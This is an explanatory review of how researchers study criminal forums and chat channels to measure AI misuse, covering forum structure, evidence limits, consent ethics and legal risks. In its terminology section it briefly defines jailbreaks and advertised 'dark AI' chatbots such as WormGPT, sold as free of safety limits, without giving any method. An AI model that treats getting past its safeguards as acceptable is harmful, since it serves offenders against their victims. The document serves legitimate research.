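# Studying criminal communities to measure AI misuse: methods and ethical limits

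## What criminal forums are and what they can show about AI misuse

An underground forum is a discussion site where members talk about crime and often trade in illegal goods and services. Some forums are on the open web and others are on the dark web, which standard browsers cannot open and common search engines do not index. Academics, police and security companies have been reading these sites since the mid-2000s to learn what offenders buy, what they know and how they organise themselves. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also read them to learn whether offenders use AI, what they use it for, and whether it makes them more dangerous.

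The material is plentiful but hard to interpret. Members write under pseudonyms, many of them have something to sell, and much of what they write has nothing to do with crime.

### Boards, threads and chat channels

*The Art of Cybercrime Community Research* (Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues, 2024), a review of 99 articles, describes the layout that most forums share. The site is divided into boards, each for a broad subject, and each board holds threads. A thread has a title and consists of a first post and its replies, in order, on one topic. Moderators may close a thread if the replies go off topic. The first post is the most informative to a researcher because its writer chose to raise the subject. A reply may answer the first post or a later reply and often makes no sense when read alone, so researchers usually analyse whole threads or first posts rather than individual replies.

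*Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a leaked copy of one forum, Nulled.io, with about 3.5 million posts from almost 300,000 users between January 2015 and May 2016. Its boards ranged from "Introductions" and "League of Legends" (a video game) to "Malicious Tools" and "Cracking Support". About 26% of first posts were crime-related, 30% were benign, and 41% were "grey", meaning they did not clearly break the law but might help someone who meant to. But crime-related threads drew 47% of all replies.

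In the same study, more than a third of "users" disclosed crime in the first post of a thread at least once, but "users" here means only the 11% of posters who ever started a thread. About 4% of everyone who posted opened a crime-related thread. The share who wrote about crime somewhere is probably higher, since the researchers did not label replies or private messages.

Marketplaces look more like online shops. Sellers post listings in categories, and each listing has a title, a price, the seller's name and rating, buyers' reviews, and usually a description. The text covers a narrower range than forum discussions, which makes it somewhat easier to process. The messaging services Telegram and Discord have much less structure. A channel is a running stream of messages, often with nothing to mark where one topic stops and the next begins. Some sites combine these types, such as a marketplace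 with its own forum.

Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton (2025) report in *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* that activity on cybercrime forums has declined and that some of it appears to have moved to chat. Their centre, a University of Cambridge group that collects and shares data on online crime, now holds 14 million messages from 1,521 cybercrime-related channels.

### Reputation and entry

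Buyers in anonymous criminal markets risk being cheated. They cannot inspect a stolen card number or a secret software flaw before paying, because once they have seen it, they can use it without paying. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market where buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Cheats undercut honest sellers, who then leave, and buyers come to assume that everything on offer is junk.

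Forums have several defences against cheating by members. Many give each account a reputation score, which other members raise or lower with their feedback. Some offer escrow, where a third party holds the money until both sides confirm the deal. Some have a section where cheated buyers can complain to the administrators, who may ban the seller. Members can inflate their own scores by praising themselves from extra accounts, so some forums accept feedback only after a trade. A high score therefore means that other accounts have approved of this one, and how reliable it is depends on the forum's rules.

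Entry rules also differ. An open forum requires little more than a working email address. At least five of the 23 forums that Campobasso and colleagues examined required an invitation, an interview or a fee. At one, the researchers were asked what they knew about penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission) and why they wanted to join. Some forums let anyone register but reserved some content for paying members, and the team bought premium subscriptions to five forums to see everything on them.

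Barriers to entry keep out some cheats by making fraud more expensive, but they also keep out ordinary members, so closed forums tend to be smaller. The largest forum in the set had 5.3 million members, while the invitation-only one had about 82,000. Most of what outsiders know about offenders and AI comes from open forums, where beginners asking for free access to a chatbot are easy to find but professional groups that recruit by invitation may never appear.

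### Cybercrime as a service

Forum members' abilities without AI matter as much as what they now say about it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how cybercrime work changed. In the 1980s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools. In the 1990s, a larger group of beginners, whom forum members still call "skids", began using other people's tools with little understanding of how they worked. The tools were hard to use, so some people began selling help with configuring them. Eventually the toolmakers found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service.

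Under cybercrime-as-a-service, a customer who wants to knock a website offline pays someone to do it and never touches the software. Other suppliers specialise in breaking into company networks and selling the access, or in renting out large groups of infected computers. Europol's *Organised Crime Online* (2025) places the dark web forums that sell stolen data in the same economy. According to ASIS's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime*, a security-industry article on Europol's 2026 threat assessment, dark web marketplaces have since fragmented, with room for specialised platforms.

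Scripts, website templates and fraud texts circulate on the forums, so most members have little reason to invent anything. These materials are sold while they work well and are often free once they work less well. Much of the effort in a criminal business goes into administration, dealing with customers and getting the money out.

Three terms come up constantly when members discuss AI:

- **Dark AI** means chatbots that sellers advertise to criminals as free of safety limits, such as WormGPT.
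- A **jailbreak** is a prompt or method that gets a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse.
- **Vibe coding** means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it, with little attention to how the code works.

Each of these could in principle let an unskilled person do something new. But a vibe-coded attack script should be compared with the script that the same person could have downloaded last year. If the downloaded script was as good, AI has changed very little. AI may make more of a difference for someone who needs a thousand plausible messages in a language they do not speak.

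### From one chat channel to shared archives

Researchers usually date the study of these communities to *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants* (Franklin, Paxson and colleagues, 2007). The paper uses over 13 million public messages from more than 100,000 nicknames, logged over seven months in 2006. They came from a criminal channel that ran on several networks of Internet Relay Chat, an early chat system. The team labelled 3,789 lines by hand and used them to train software that sorted the rest.

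The logs contained 974,951 credit card numbers, but only 100,490 were distinct, and 87,143 of those passed the arithmetic check that a valid card number must satisfy. A raw count would have overstated the number of distinct cards almost tenfold. Anyone who counts posts about AI can make the same mistake, because sellers repeat their adverts.

Franklin and colleagues acknowledged two other gaps. They had no private messages, which contained most of the details of actual deals, and they could not tell whether a given seller meant to deliver. Someone advertising stolen social security numbers might only want to trick buyers into paying first. Soon after publication, Shostack + Friends Blog's *Thoughts on "Internet Miscreants"* (2007) called it a very good paper but pointed out a third gap, that it did not explain how the researchers chose their networks and channels. Farrow's *Interview with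 Stefan Savage* may partly explain the choice. Savage, one of Franklin's co-authors, recalls putting a summer intern to work on a big set of chat data that the group had "gotten our hands on", so the researchers seem to have had the data before they had their questions.

Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues conclude that research on criminal forums is often more art than science, with researchers exploring whatever data they can get rather than testing a hypothesis set beforehand. In just over half of the 99 articles they reviewed, the researchers had scraped the data themselves, using software to copy a site's pages into a database. Pankow and colleagues say this usually produced fragmented, outdated snapshots that were hard to compare.

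Shared archives let a second team go back to the same forum posts and check the first team's reading of them, which almost nobody could do in 2007. The DarkNet Market Archives hold copies of 89 markets and more than 37 forums, mostly from 2011 to 2015. AZSecure covers 51 forums up to 2019. CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of scraped underground forums, first appeared in 2018 and is still growing.

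### Why look for AI misuse here

Offenders generally do not answer surveys about their offending. Pankow and colleagues note that surveys, interviews and official records each give a partial picture of crime, and usually a late one. AI companies have better data in one respect, since they can see what people type into their products. But a company cannot see what a rival's customers do, what people do with downloaded models at home, or what its own users do with an answer after copying it. Companies and security vendors publish reports on misuse, but Hughes, Collier and Thomas observe that they generally keep the underlying data to themselves. Forum posts are open to outside researchers, carry dates, and go back well before ChatGPT, so researchers can compare posts from before and after its release. Members write the posts for each other rather than for researchers, though they still have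 plenty of reasons to lie.

### Five claims about AI and crime

Statements about "criminals using AI" run together several claims that need very different evidence. They form a ladder:

1. Members talk about AI.
2. Members try it.
3. Members sell it or buy it.
4. Members use it in crimes.
5. AI raises the harm that crime does.

The claims are ordered by how hard each is to establish, not by the steps a criminal goes through. For example, a fraudster can use an ordinary chatbot without buying anything, and a seller can advertise a tool that nobody has tried.

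In an invented thread on a money-making board, an account with a good reputation score advertises a dark AI writing tool for $60 a month. A second member asks why anyone would pay when jailbreaks are free. A third says they bought the tool last week and it saved them hours. A fourth claims to have made $2,000 by sending its messages to strangers. A fifth calls the seller a fraud, and then two accounts that joined the day before reply that the tool is excellent.

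| Rung | What the thread supports directly | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Seven accounts discussed a dark AI tool | Whether they are seven people, and how common such threads are |
| Try | One member says they used it | Output from the tool, or a description detailed enough to check |
| Sell or buy | Someone offered a tool at a stated price | That the tool exists, and that anyone paid for it and received it |
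| Use in crime | One member says they did | A victim's report, a court file or an AI company's records |
| Raise harm | Nothing | Losses with AI, compared with what the same offenders would have caused without it |

An advert is good evidence that something was offered for sale but poor evidence that it was sold. Franklin and colleagues had this problem with the social security numbers they studied. Sales can sometimes be checked against outside records. Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues cite a team that verified marketplace deals against the public record of Bitcoin payments.

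The only evidence in a thread that a member committed a crime is the member's own claim. Hoheisel and colleagues say they had no data linking posts on Nulled.io to criminal acts or convictions. Their crime-related category is also broader than it sounds. One of their examples is a member asking for help compiling a program that takes remote control of a computer. The post shows that the member wanted a criminal tool, but not that they ever used one.

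Court records can help link forum activity to alleged crimes. Campobasso and colleagues searched their forums for 836 aliases of people whom the authorities had charged with cybercrime. The alias of one man, accused of hosting websites for criminals, appeared on six forums. The researchers found adverts that matched the indictment, with compatible dates, on three forums. They found discussion of the same kind of hosting but no sign of trade on two others, and an account with no posts on the sixth. A researcher who had seen only one of these forums might have placed the alias on the third rung, on the first, or on none.

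However candid its members are, a forum thread can't show whether AI increased harm, which is the fifth rung. Even if the member did make $2,000, they might have made the same amount with a free template from another forum. In that case, AI saved the member some time, and the victims lost what they would have lost anyway. Finding out whether AI made a difference requires figures on losses over time and some way to estimate what would have happened without the tool.

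Forums provide little evidence of AI use in the later stages of fraud. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud talk on the dark web forum Dread, sorts activity by stage, from acquiring capabilities to carrying out a fraud and extracting the money. AI vocabulary was already present in the early stages before ChatGPT. In the last two stages, execution and extraction, only 8 of more than 1,000 recorded events involved AI, and the first came 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Fraudsters may rarely use AI in these stages, or they may see no reason to mention which software wrote the message when they describe how they took the money. Counting posts cannot show which explanation is correct.

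## Studying people without their consent

Informed consent means that a person agrees to take part in research after the researcher has explained what it involves, and is free to refuse or to drop out later. Researchers who study forums rarely get this consent, and most members whose posts end up in a dataset will never know they were studied.

Researchers can ask an ethics board to waive the consent requirement. An ethics board is the university committee that approves research on people, called an institutional review board in the US.

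### The usual argument for a waiver

Di Tizio, Atondo Siu and colleagues (2023), in *A Graph-based Stratified Sampling Methodology for the Analysis of (Underground) Forums*, needed people to read and label forum posts so that software could learn to recognise talk of crime. They gave three reasons for doing this without consent:

1. Members hide behind usernames, so the researchers would have to identify them before asking them.
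2. The posts come from the public internet.
3. The study concerns collective behaviour, and the researchers do not try to identify particular members.

The ethics committee of Cambridge's computer science department approved the study. The team paraphrased its example posts to make them harder to trace to their writers.

A researcher who knows only a username could still ask for consent on the many forums that have private messages. But big forums have millions of members, most of them active only briefly, so most requests would go to abandoned accounts. If someone did reply, the researcher might not be able to tell who they were, a difficulty that UKRI, the UK's public research funder, raises in *Internet-mediated research*. Asking can also be intrusive or harmful in itself, according to the British Sociological Association's *Ethics Guidelines and Collated Resources for Digital Research*.

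A better argument for not seeking consent is that researchers couldn't ask everyone, and that trying would do more harm than good. This works for a study of a million posts, but much less well for a researcher who picks twenty accounts and reads everything they wrote, because writing to twenty people is easy.

The point about collective behaviour also fits some studies better than others. Someone counting the threads that mention ChatGPT does not need to know who wrote them. But Hughes and colleagues describe a line of research that tries to pick out the "key actors" on a forum, and Campobasso and colleagues searched for the aliases of people charged with cybercrime. Those aliases came from public sources and an ethics board approved the work, but searching for particular people is hard to describe as research on collective behaviour.

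### What the codes require

Computer scientists often use *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), which adapts the principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 US guide to ethics in medical and behavioural research. The Menlo Report's conditions for waiving consent come from US federal rules. Criminologists have the British Society of Criminology's *Statement of Ethics*, and Hughes and colleagues cite eight papers that relied on it to justify not obtaining consent. Canada's national policy is the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)*.

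| | *The Menlo Report* (US rules) | British Society of Criminology | Panel on Research Ethics (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | No more than minimal risk to subjects | Minimise personal harm; no fixed limit | No more than minimal risk to participants |
| Effect of going without consent | Will not adversely affect subjects' rights and welfare | Protect dignity and autonomy at all times | Unlikely to adversely affect participants' welfare |
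| Reason | The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver | The topic is exceptionally important, or the behaviour is public or collective and researchers cannot ask individuals | Requiring prior consent would make it impossible or impracticable to do the research and answer the question properly, given its design |
| Scope | No separate condition | No separate condition | The researcher defines the exact nature and extent of the change |
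| Afterwards | Give subjects further relevant information whenever appropriate | No separate condition | Any plan to debrief people follows the policy's rules, which require debriefing and a chance to withdraw data where possible, practicable and appropriate |

In the US and Canada, research without consent must meet all the conditions. The British statement is advisory. The society calls it "an aspirational code, not a prescriptive one", but does tell researchers to seek advice before doing covert work.

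The codes differ most on whether the difficulty of getting consent justifies doing without it. US and Canadian researchers can argue that asking for consent would make the study impracticable, although in Canada this means hardship that puts the research at risk, not just inconvenience. The British society does not count difficulty of access as an exceptional circumstance, so a researcher cannot justify covert work by saying that hackers are hard to reach. The researcher has to show that the topic is important enough, as with past research on the National Front, a British far-right party, or that the study is of something like a crowd or a riot. A forum resembles a riot in that researchers could not get consent from everyone present, but forum posts, unlike shouts in a riot, can stay searchable under a username for twenty years.

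Minimal risk is the hardest condition for forum research to meet, because members could go to prison for what they describe. Dittrich and Kenneally want boards to compare a study's risks with those people already face in ordinary use of the technology. By that standard, a study that publishes only totals adds very little risk, since police and security companies already read the same forums. A study that links one person's accounts across several sites adds more risk, even if every post was public.

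Telling people about a study afterwards is no easier than asking for their consent beforehand. Dittrich and Kenneally expect that researchers who study crime will fairly often ask to skip telling them, too. The Canadian panel wants ethics boards to examine such requests more closely, because people who never learn of a study cannot ask questions about it or withdraw their data.

*Using internet and Social media data*, from the London School of Economics, suggests a middle way for some sources, such as small public blogs. The researcher can get permission from a moderator or post a notice that lets people opt out. On a criminal forum, a notice would probably change what members wrote, and the moderators may be involved in the trade themselves. Canadian researchers do not need a group's permission to study it critically, because otherwise nobody could investigate abuse inside an institution.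 By the same reasoning, a forum's administrators should not be able to veto a study, though their permission would not amount to consent from the members.

Shared archives such as CrimeBB complicate the Canadian rules. The conditions in the table do not cover "secondary use", where researchers reuse identifiable information that someone collected for another purpose. *Privacy and confidentiality*, from the Justice Institute of British Columbia, explains that a separate article sets six conditions for secondary use. If the information cannot identify anyone, a board still reviews the study, but the researchers do not need consent. Which rules apply therefore depends largely on whether a board thinks a username identifies a person.

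During consultation on the draft Menlo principles, EPIC (2012), a US privacy group, objected that they were non-binding, unenforceable and gave individuals few rights. It wanted the Department of Homeland Security, which had sponsored the work, to follow federal privacy law instead. In the final version, Dittrich and Kenneally still recommend no enforcement mechanism and say they hope to make self-regulation more consistent. They do include respect for the law as a principle, and they warn that a board's waiver may not remove legal liability. This partly answers EPIC's objections, but it gives forum members no new way to object.

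### How public is a forum?

Whether forum posts are public depends on what "public" means. Sugiura's *Researching Online Forums* treats a forum as public if people can read it without registering, and as private if it requires registration and a password. Hughes and colleagues describe forum data as often publicly available in the sense that anyone can open an account. A criminal forum that lets anyone register with a working email address is therefore private by Sugiura's definition but public by theirs.

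The Canadian panel's *Does Research Using Social Media Platforms Require Research Ethics Board Review?* sets a stricter test. Researchers can skip review only if the information is in the public domain and people have no reasonable expectation of privacy. An open registration page is decent evidence that the information is in the public domain, but it does not settle whether people can reasonably expect privacy.

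The argument that posts are public gets weaker as access gets harder. An email check keeps out almost nobody, so members can hardly think of it as protection. When entry requires a fee, an interview or an invitation, members can see that somebody is choosing who gets in. Their posts may still be worth studying, but a researcher who has paid or talked their way in should not describe the posts as public. The case for waiving consent then has to rest on low risk and the importance of the topic.

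Researchers cannot claim that private messages are public, because the writers never meant them to be. Scrapers cannot collect these messages, but leaked copies of forums sometimes include them, and 18.8% of the articles that Hughes and colleagues reviewed used leaked data. The messages may also contain personal details of victims who never joined the forum. An ethics board has to weigh these intrusions against the messages' value as evidence, since they can be unusually good evidence of actual trades.

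The standard argument does not address children. The British society asks for particular care with children in internet research, and says researchers must consult young people themselves rather than rely on consent from a care or penal institution. A researcher reading pseudonymous posts cannot tell which members are minors, but some probably are, given that a forum like Nulled.io had a board for a popular video game. A consent waiver for the whole forum covers them too, so it makes sense to judge a study's risks as if some of its subjects were minors.

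Some forum members know that strangers can read their posts but expect that few will. In *Ethical Approaches to Studying Cybercrime*, Pickering, Roth and Webber draw on privacy research which found that people care more about whether others use their information appropriately than about keeping it secret. They want ethics boards to ask whether researchers have considered what members of the particular forum expect, instead of asking in absolute terms whether consent can be waived.

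Defenders of this research can reply that members of criminal forums expect to be watched. Campobasso and colleagues note that administrators often warn members about police and bots. This is a good reply to the claim that members think nobody is watching, but a weaker defence of keeping their posts in a database for decades, which is different from a police officer reading a thread.

Pickering and colleagues ask whether criminals have given up their right to privacy, which would be a blunter defence of studying them without consent. It would not cover the many people in these datasets who may have done nothing illegal. In *Entanglement*, Paquet-Clouston, García and colleagues (2022) matched usernames on a legal forum about internet marketing against those on cybercrime forums. At least 7.2% of the legal forum's users had also posted on a cybercrime forum. For most of the others, the study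 offers no evidence of any link to crime, but their comments were also in the dataset.

### Reading, joining, paying and buying

Researchers also have to decide how far they will go to gain access to a community. Passive reading, or lurking, affects the people under study the least because it doesn't change what they write and gives them no money. Pickering and colleagues accept that lurking can be justified for this reason, provided that researchers weigh its benefits against what members expect.

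Joining under a false identity adds deception. Campobasso and colleagues came close to this at a forum that screened applicants. When asked why they wanted to join, they gave generic answers that suggested a commercial interest. They did not invent a criminal record, but the forum would presumably have turned them away if they had said they were from a university. Under the Canadian policy, research that involves deception must meet every condition for a waiver. Pickering and colleagues add that researchers must avoid anything that looks like entrapment, so a researcher who joins under a cover story should not encourage anyone to offer a criminal service.

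Paying for entry gives money to people who run a criminal market. Campobasso and colleagues judged forums by their reputation in communities they could already read, and paid two registration fees, neither above $100. Premium access to closed sections often cost them about $10 for a month. They turned down an upgrade at another forum that required $147 and 100 posts, citing both the higher fee and "additional problems" without saying which mattered more. The posts seem the bigger objection, because a researcher who writes 100 of them contributes to the forum and might later end up studying their own posts. The team's ethics board approved the project.

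Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, paid $200 to register on exploit.in, a large Russian-language forum, where they studied the trade in tools that hide malicious software from antivirus programs. This was at least twice what Campobasso and colleagues had paid for any one registration. Jeannot and colleagues say that the payment bought only the ability to observe, and that they did not interact or trade with members. That answers a worry about taking part in crime, but the forum still has the $200. (Whether such a payment is lawful is a separate question.)

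One team's access fee adds little to a large forum's income, but fees from twenty teams would add more. With a shared archive, one team can pay and the others can use its copy. Researchers who never pay and use only free forums may miss the more capable offenders.

Buying goods goes further than any of these studies did. A purchase would show whether the seller delivers, which reading cannot. But it pays the seller directly, and if the goods are stolen card numbers, the researcher has paid for something taken from a victim. A month's subscription to a dark AI chatbot has no such direct victim, so it is easier to defend, but it still pays someone to sell tools to criminals. Buying is easiest to justify when a single purchase could settle whether a widely reported product exists.

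### Asking offenders directly

Researchers can get consent if they are willing to talk to offenders. In *Interviewing cybercrime offenders*, Hutchings and Holt interviewed six researchers who had done so, including each other. The main drawback is that participants are hard to recruit. Several studies had fewer than 20. One researcher recruited 54 people using eight methods over two years, but found only five of those people at three hacker conferences. Another set of 80 interviews took ten years.

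Recruiting participants on the forums often goes badly. One researcher who posted a request on a mailing list found some participants but also started an escalating argument. In another case, moderators deleted the recruitment posts and threatened to delete accounts. *Surveying the Hackers*, which used online questionnaires, describes reactions to this kind of research as "ranging from wary to hostile" and lists a cyberattack among the risks.

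People who agree to take part may not be candid. One of the six researchers told Hutchings and Holt that members of the hacker group Anonymous had used a separate chatroom to coordinate their answers to a journalist, mainly for fun. The same researcher warned that a talkative group may not have hacked anything. The most interesting offenders are often the most secretive because they have the most to lose.

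Ethical safeguards cause some of the lost candour. One interviewer asked participants not to mention crimes they were planning, because hearing about them might oblige the interviewer to tell the police. Police sometimes ask for interview data. In one case, officers wanted the interview of a suspect who claimed to have taken part in a study, but the researcher had removed all identifying details and could not confirm the claim. Offenders who know that police may ask have good reason to leave things out, even when the researcher is careful.

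Interviews have a large advantage for studying AI misuse because researchers can ask offenders how they did the same work before chatbots and what software they used, a detail forum posts often leave out. But the answers are self-reported, and twenty volunteers cannot show how common a practice is. Interviewees can also consent only for themselves, so if one describes a partner's crimes, the partner has not agreed to be studied.

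### How many papers report an ethics review

Hughes and colleagues found that 82.8% of the 99 articles in their 2024 review mentioned neither approval from an ethics board nor an exemption. That is 82 articles. Of the other 17, 11 reported approval and six an exemption. (The review also gives figures of 13.0% and 8.7% for these two groups, but 11 and six out of 99 are 11.1% and 6.1%.)

About four in five of the studies, 82 articles, did not report ethics approval, though Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some may have had it. Readers of those articles cannot tell whether anyone outside the research team considered the risks to the people in the data.

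A lack of guidance may be part of the explanation. Pickering and colleagues looked at guidance from UK funders, professional bodies and universities, and found little on cybercrime outside terrorism and extremism. Oxford was an exception, with advice on deception and dark web studies. Researchers also disagree about whether passive analysis of forum data needs ethics review, and some boards treat it as exempt.

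There is little evidence of change since the review. Jeannot and colleagues say the review motivated their ethical choices, and their paper has a section explaining the fee, the removal of usernames and the focus on overall patterns. But that section names no ethics board, so the paper would probably have counted among the 82.8%. One paper cannot show a trend. To find one, researchers would have to repeat the review's count on papers published since 2024, counting papers that discuss ethics separately from those that report a board's decision.

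## Legal risks of collecting and holding forum data

Ethics approval does not make a project legal. A team has to follow the laws of the country it works in, and sometimes those of the countries where the forum's servers and members are. Most of the legal protection that governments have offered researchers since 2022 is for security testing, or looking for flaws in a computer system so that the owner can fix them. These protections often do not cover a criminologist who copies a forum to count posts about chatbots, because they are doing social research and have no flaw to report to the forum's owner.

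### Getting into the forum

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization and also "exceeding authorized access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court decided that he had not broken the Act, because a person exceeds authorized access only by getting into parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they are allowed to access.

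On this reading, a researcher who registers on a forum in the ordinary way can read whatever the account displays. Using a stolen password or a software flaw to reach a paid section is still a crime. The Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier can put something off limits or whether a written rule can too, so breaking a forum's rule against bots might still be a crime.

Two other cases suggest that it usually would not. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not break the Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test job websites for discrimination with fake profiles, which the sites prohibited. A federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service was not a crime under the Act. *Sandvig* is closer to forum research because it involved social scientists and false accounts, but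 a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, which does not cover a study of what forum members say. Social researchers can make more use of the policy's guidance that prosecutors should generally not charge someone just for breaking a website's terms of service, for example by using a pseudonym where the site bans them. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits, and the department can change it.

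According to the US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020), someone who reads and collects openly posted messages on criminal forums without communicating with anyone faces "practically no risk of federal criminal liability". Using an invented name is fine as long as it is not part of a fraud or another crime. Using a real person's identity without permission can cause legal problems, and impersonating a federal official is a crime.

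The guidance is for private security staff who gather information for defence, so it applies to academics only by analogy. The analogy works well for passive reading, because the reasoning depends on lawful access to the forum and the absence of criminal intent, not on the reader's job. But the guidance covers only federal criminal law, and it excludes forums that trade in drugs or child abuse images.

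The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is stricter and has no defence for research. A person commits an offence by trying to access a program or data when they know that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if they lack the consent of whoever is entitled to control that access. An administrator who lets anyone register has presumably consented to people reading the forum, but it is much less clear whether that consent covers a bot that the rules prohibit.

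In practice, a criminal forum's administrator is unlikely to complain to the police, and prosecutors in England and Wales bring a case only if they think it is in the public interest. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, one security researcher told a senior police officer about accessing a criminal's network. The officer told the researcher not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. A university's lawyers may want a firmer assurance.

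Breaking terms of service can also lead to a civil lawsuit. A criminal forum is unlikely to sue, but Discord, Reddit or Telegram could. hiQ succeeded under the hacking law but later lost for breach of contract, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against it. The social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, partly over scraping for the group's research. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, but by then the group had spent months defending itself.

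Copyright law gives academics somewhat better protection. In the UK, people with lawful access to material may copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research, and a contract cannot override that right. EU law has a similar rule for research organisations. Neither rule is a defence to a hacking charge. The UK exception also does not let researchers give their copies to others without the copyright owner's permission, which makes it harder to run shared archives.

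### Reforms for security testers

The UK government has promised to change the Computer Misuse Act. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", as Computer Weekly reported. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026), an MP asked in February whether the defence would cover threat intelligence, which includes monitoring criminal forums. Jarvis replied that a review of the Act was under way. In May 2026 the government included reform of the Act in its plans for new laws. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) describes the aim as helping cyber security professionals secure computer systems, alongside new police powers.

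People briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. They would also need to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 people hold, or 0.4% of the cyber security workforce. Few criminologists are likely to hold it, and copying a forum's posts is a different activity from scanning for flaws.

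The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal. In summer 2026, the CyberUp Campaign still expected the change to come in a forthcoming National Security Bill (*Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*). A defence that included threat intelligence would be more useful to forum researchers, but social scientists would still have to show that their work counted as cyber security.

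Some EU countries have already gone further for security testers. Belgium in 2023 and Portugal in December 2025 introduced protection for people who find flaws and report them under set conditions. The EU's Digital Services Act helps social researchers by giving approved academics access to data from very large platforms. But this access covers only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, far more than the largest forum that Campobasso and colleagues studied had.

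### Posting and paying

A researcher who starts talking to members takes on more legal risk. The Department of Justice considers general questions only marginally risky, although they may draw the attention of investigators watching the forum. Posting what appears to be a request for someone to commit a crime is much riskier, and so is helping a member. Someone who gives technical advice about malware, knowing it will help another person break into a network, could be guilty of aiding and abetting if the break-in happens. A researcher who helps with a member's phishing software to keep a conversation about AI going could be liable in the same way.

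Some forums ask newcomers to prove they are criminals by buying or supplying malware or stolen data. The department warns that complying may be illegal and advises organisations to write rules for their staff before they start. It also recommends recording what staff did and why, since investigators may not be able to tell a researcher from an offender.

The department's advice on buying stolen data is of limited use to academics because it mostly concerns companies that buy back their own data, or security firms that have the owner's permission. Federal prosecutors have not typically brought charges in those cases. Someone who knowingly buys other people's data without permission is more likely to face an investigation. The main federal law on stolen card numbers requires an intent to defraud. A researcher lacks that intent, but may have to convince investigators of it.

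UK law is stricter about stolen personal data. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. Researchers have a defence if they obtained the data for academic publication and reasonably believed that doing so was in the public interest. A team that wanted a sample of stolen records to check one seller's claim would have to explain why a less intrusive check would not be enough.

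Sanctions law covers any payment to a sanctioned person, however small and whatever the researcher buys. The US government can impose civil penalties even if the researcher did not know who the seller was. Criminal charges require a wilful violation, which is hard to prove when the seller is anonymous. UK civil penalties have not required proof of knowledge since June 2022.

Governments can also sanction a whole market. The US Treasury listed the Russian-language drug market Hydra in 2022 and Genesis Market, which sold stolen login details, in 2023. Paying an entry fee to a listed site could therefore break the law even if the researcher never bought anything from a member. Researchers can search sanctions lists for the site's name and the seller's aliases. The US list also includes some cryptocurrency addresses, so they can search for the payment address too. Finding no match reduces the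 risk but does not establish who receives the money.

### Leaked databases, malware and illegal images

Keeping a leaked copy of a forum can be illegal even if the research team played no part in the hack. The UK offence of obtaining personal data without consent also covers keeping it without the consent of whoever controlled it when the researcher obtained it. For a leaked forum, that could be the administrators. Asking them would be unwise, so the team would have to rely on the defence for academic publication. In the US, the risk depends more on what the leak contains and what the team intends to do with it.

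Holding malware for study is usually legal, but UK law makes it an offence to obtain hacking tools in order to commit or assist a computer crime, or to supply them believing that someone is likely to use them that way. An archive that shares forum attachments with other universities therefore takes on more risk than one that distributes only text.

Child abuse images are a much more serious problem because possession is itself a crime. US federal law has no exception for research, but it has a narrow defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. In the UK, a "legitimate reason" can be a defence to possession. A university lecturer relied on this defence in *Atkins v DPP* (2000), where the High Court accepted that research could be a legitimate reason but said courts should be sceptical of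 the claim. The defence does not cover "making" an image, which includes knowingly downloading one.

Researchers usually leave images out of the scrape to avoid collecting illegal ones. In *Understanding eWhoring*, Hutchings and Pastrana (2019) studied a fraud in which offenders pose as someone else in online sexual encounters, usually with stolen pictures. They analysed 6,519 posts from 297 threads and collected no images or attachments. They also arranged to report any illegal images they encountered to the Internet Watch Foundation, the UK's reporting hotline.

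Hughes and colleagues describe another project on the same fraud. Its researchers did download packs of images, after making arrangements with their ethics board and national hotline, and unexpectedly found child abuse images. This is good evidence that researchers cannot judge from a forum's apparent subject whether its attachments are safe to collect.

These laws also apply to AI-generated images. UK law treats a realistic generated image of child abuse much like a photograph, and has a separate offence for drawings and cartoons. US law covers generated images that are indistinguishable from real ones, images altered to show an identifiable child, and obscene drawings. The limits are still in dispute. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that the Constitution protected one man's private possession of obscene AI-generated images, and the government appealed.

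Lawmakers have mostly targeted the creation and publication of sexual images of adults made without consent. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers publication, and the UK made it an offence that year to create such an image or ask someone else to. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise some forms of sharing by June 2027. Publishing an example in a paper could break these laws, though none is mainly aimed at researchers who hold such files.

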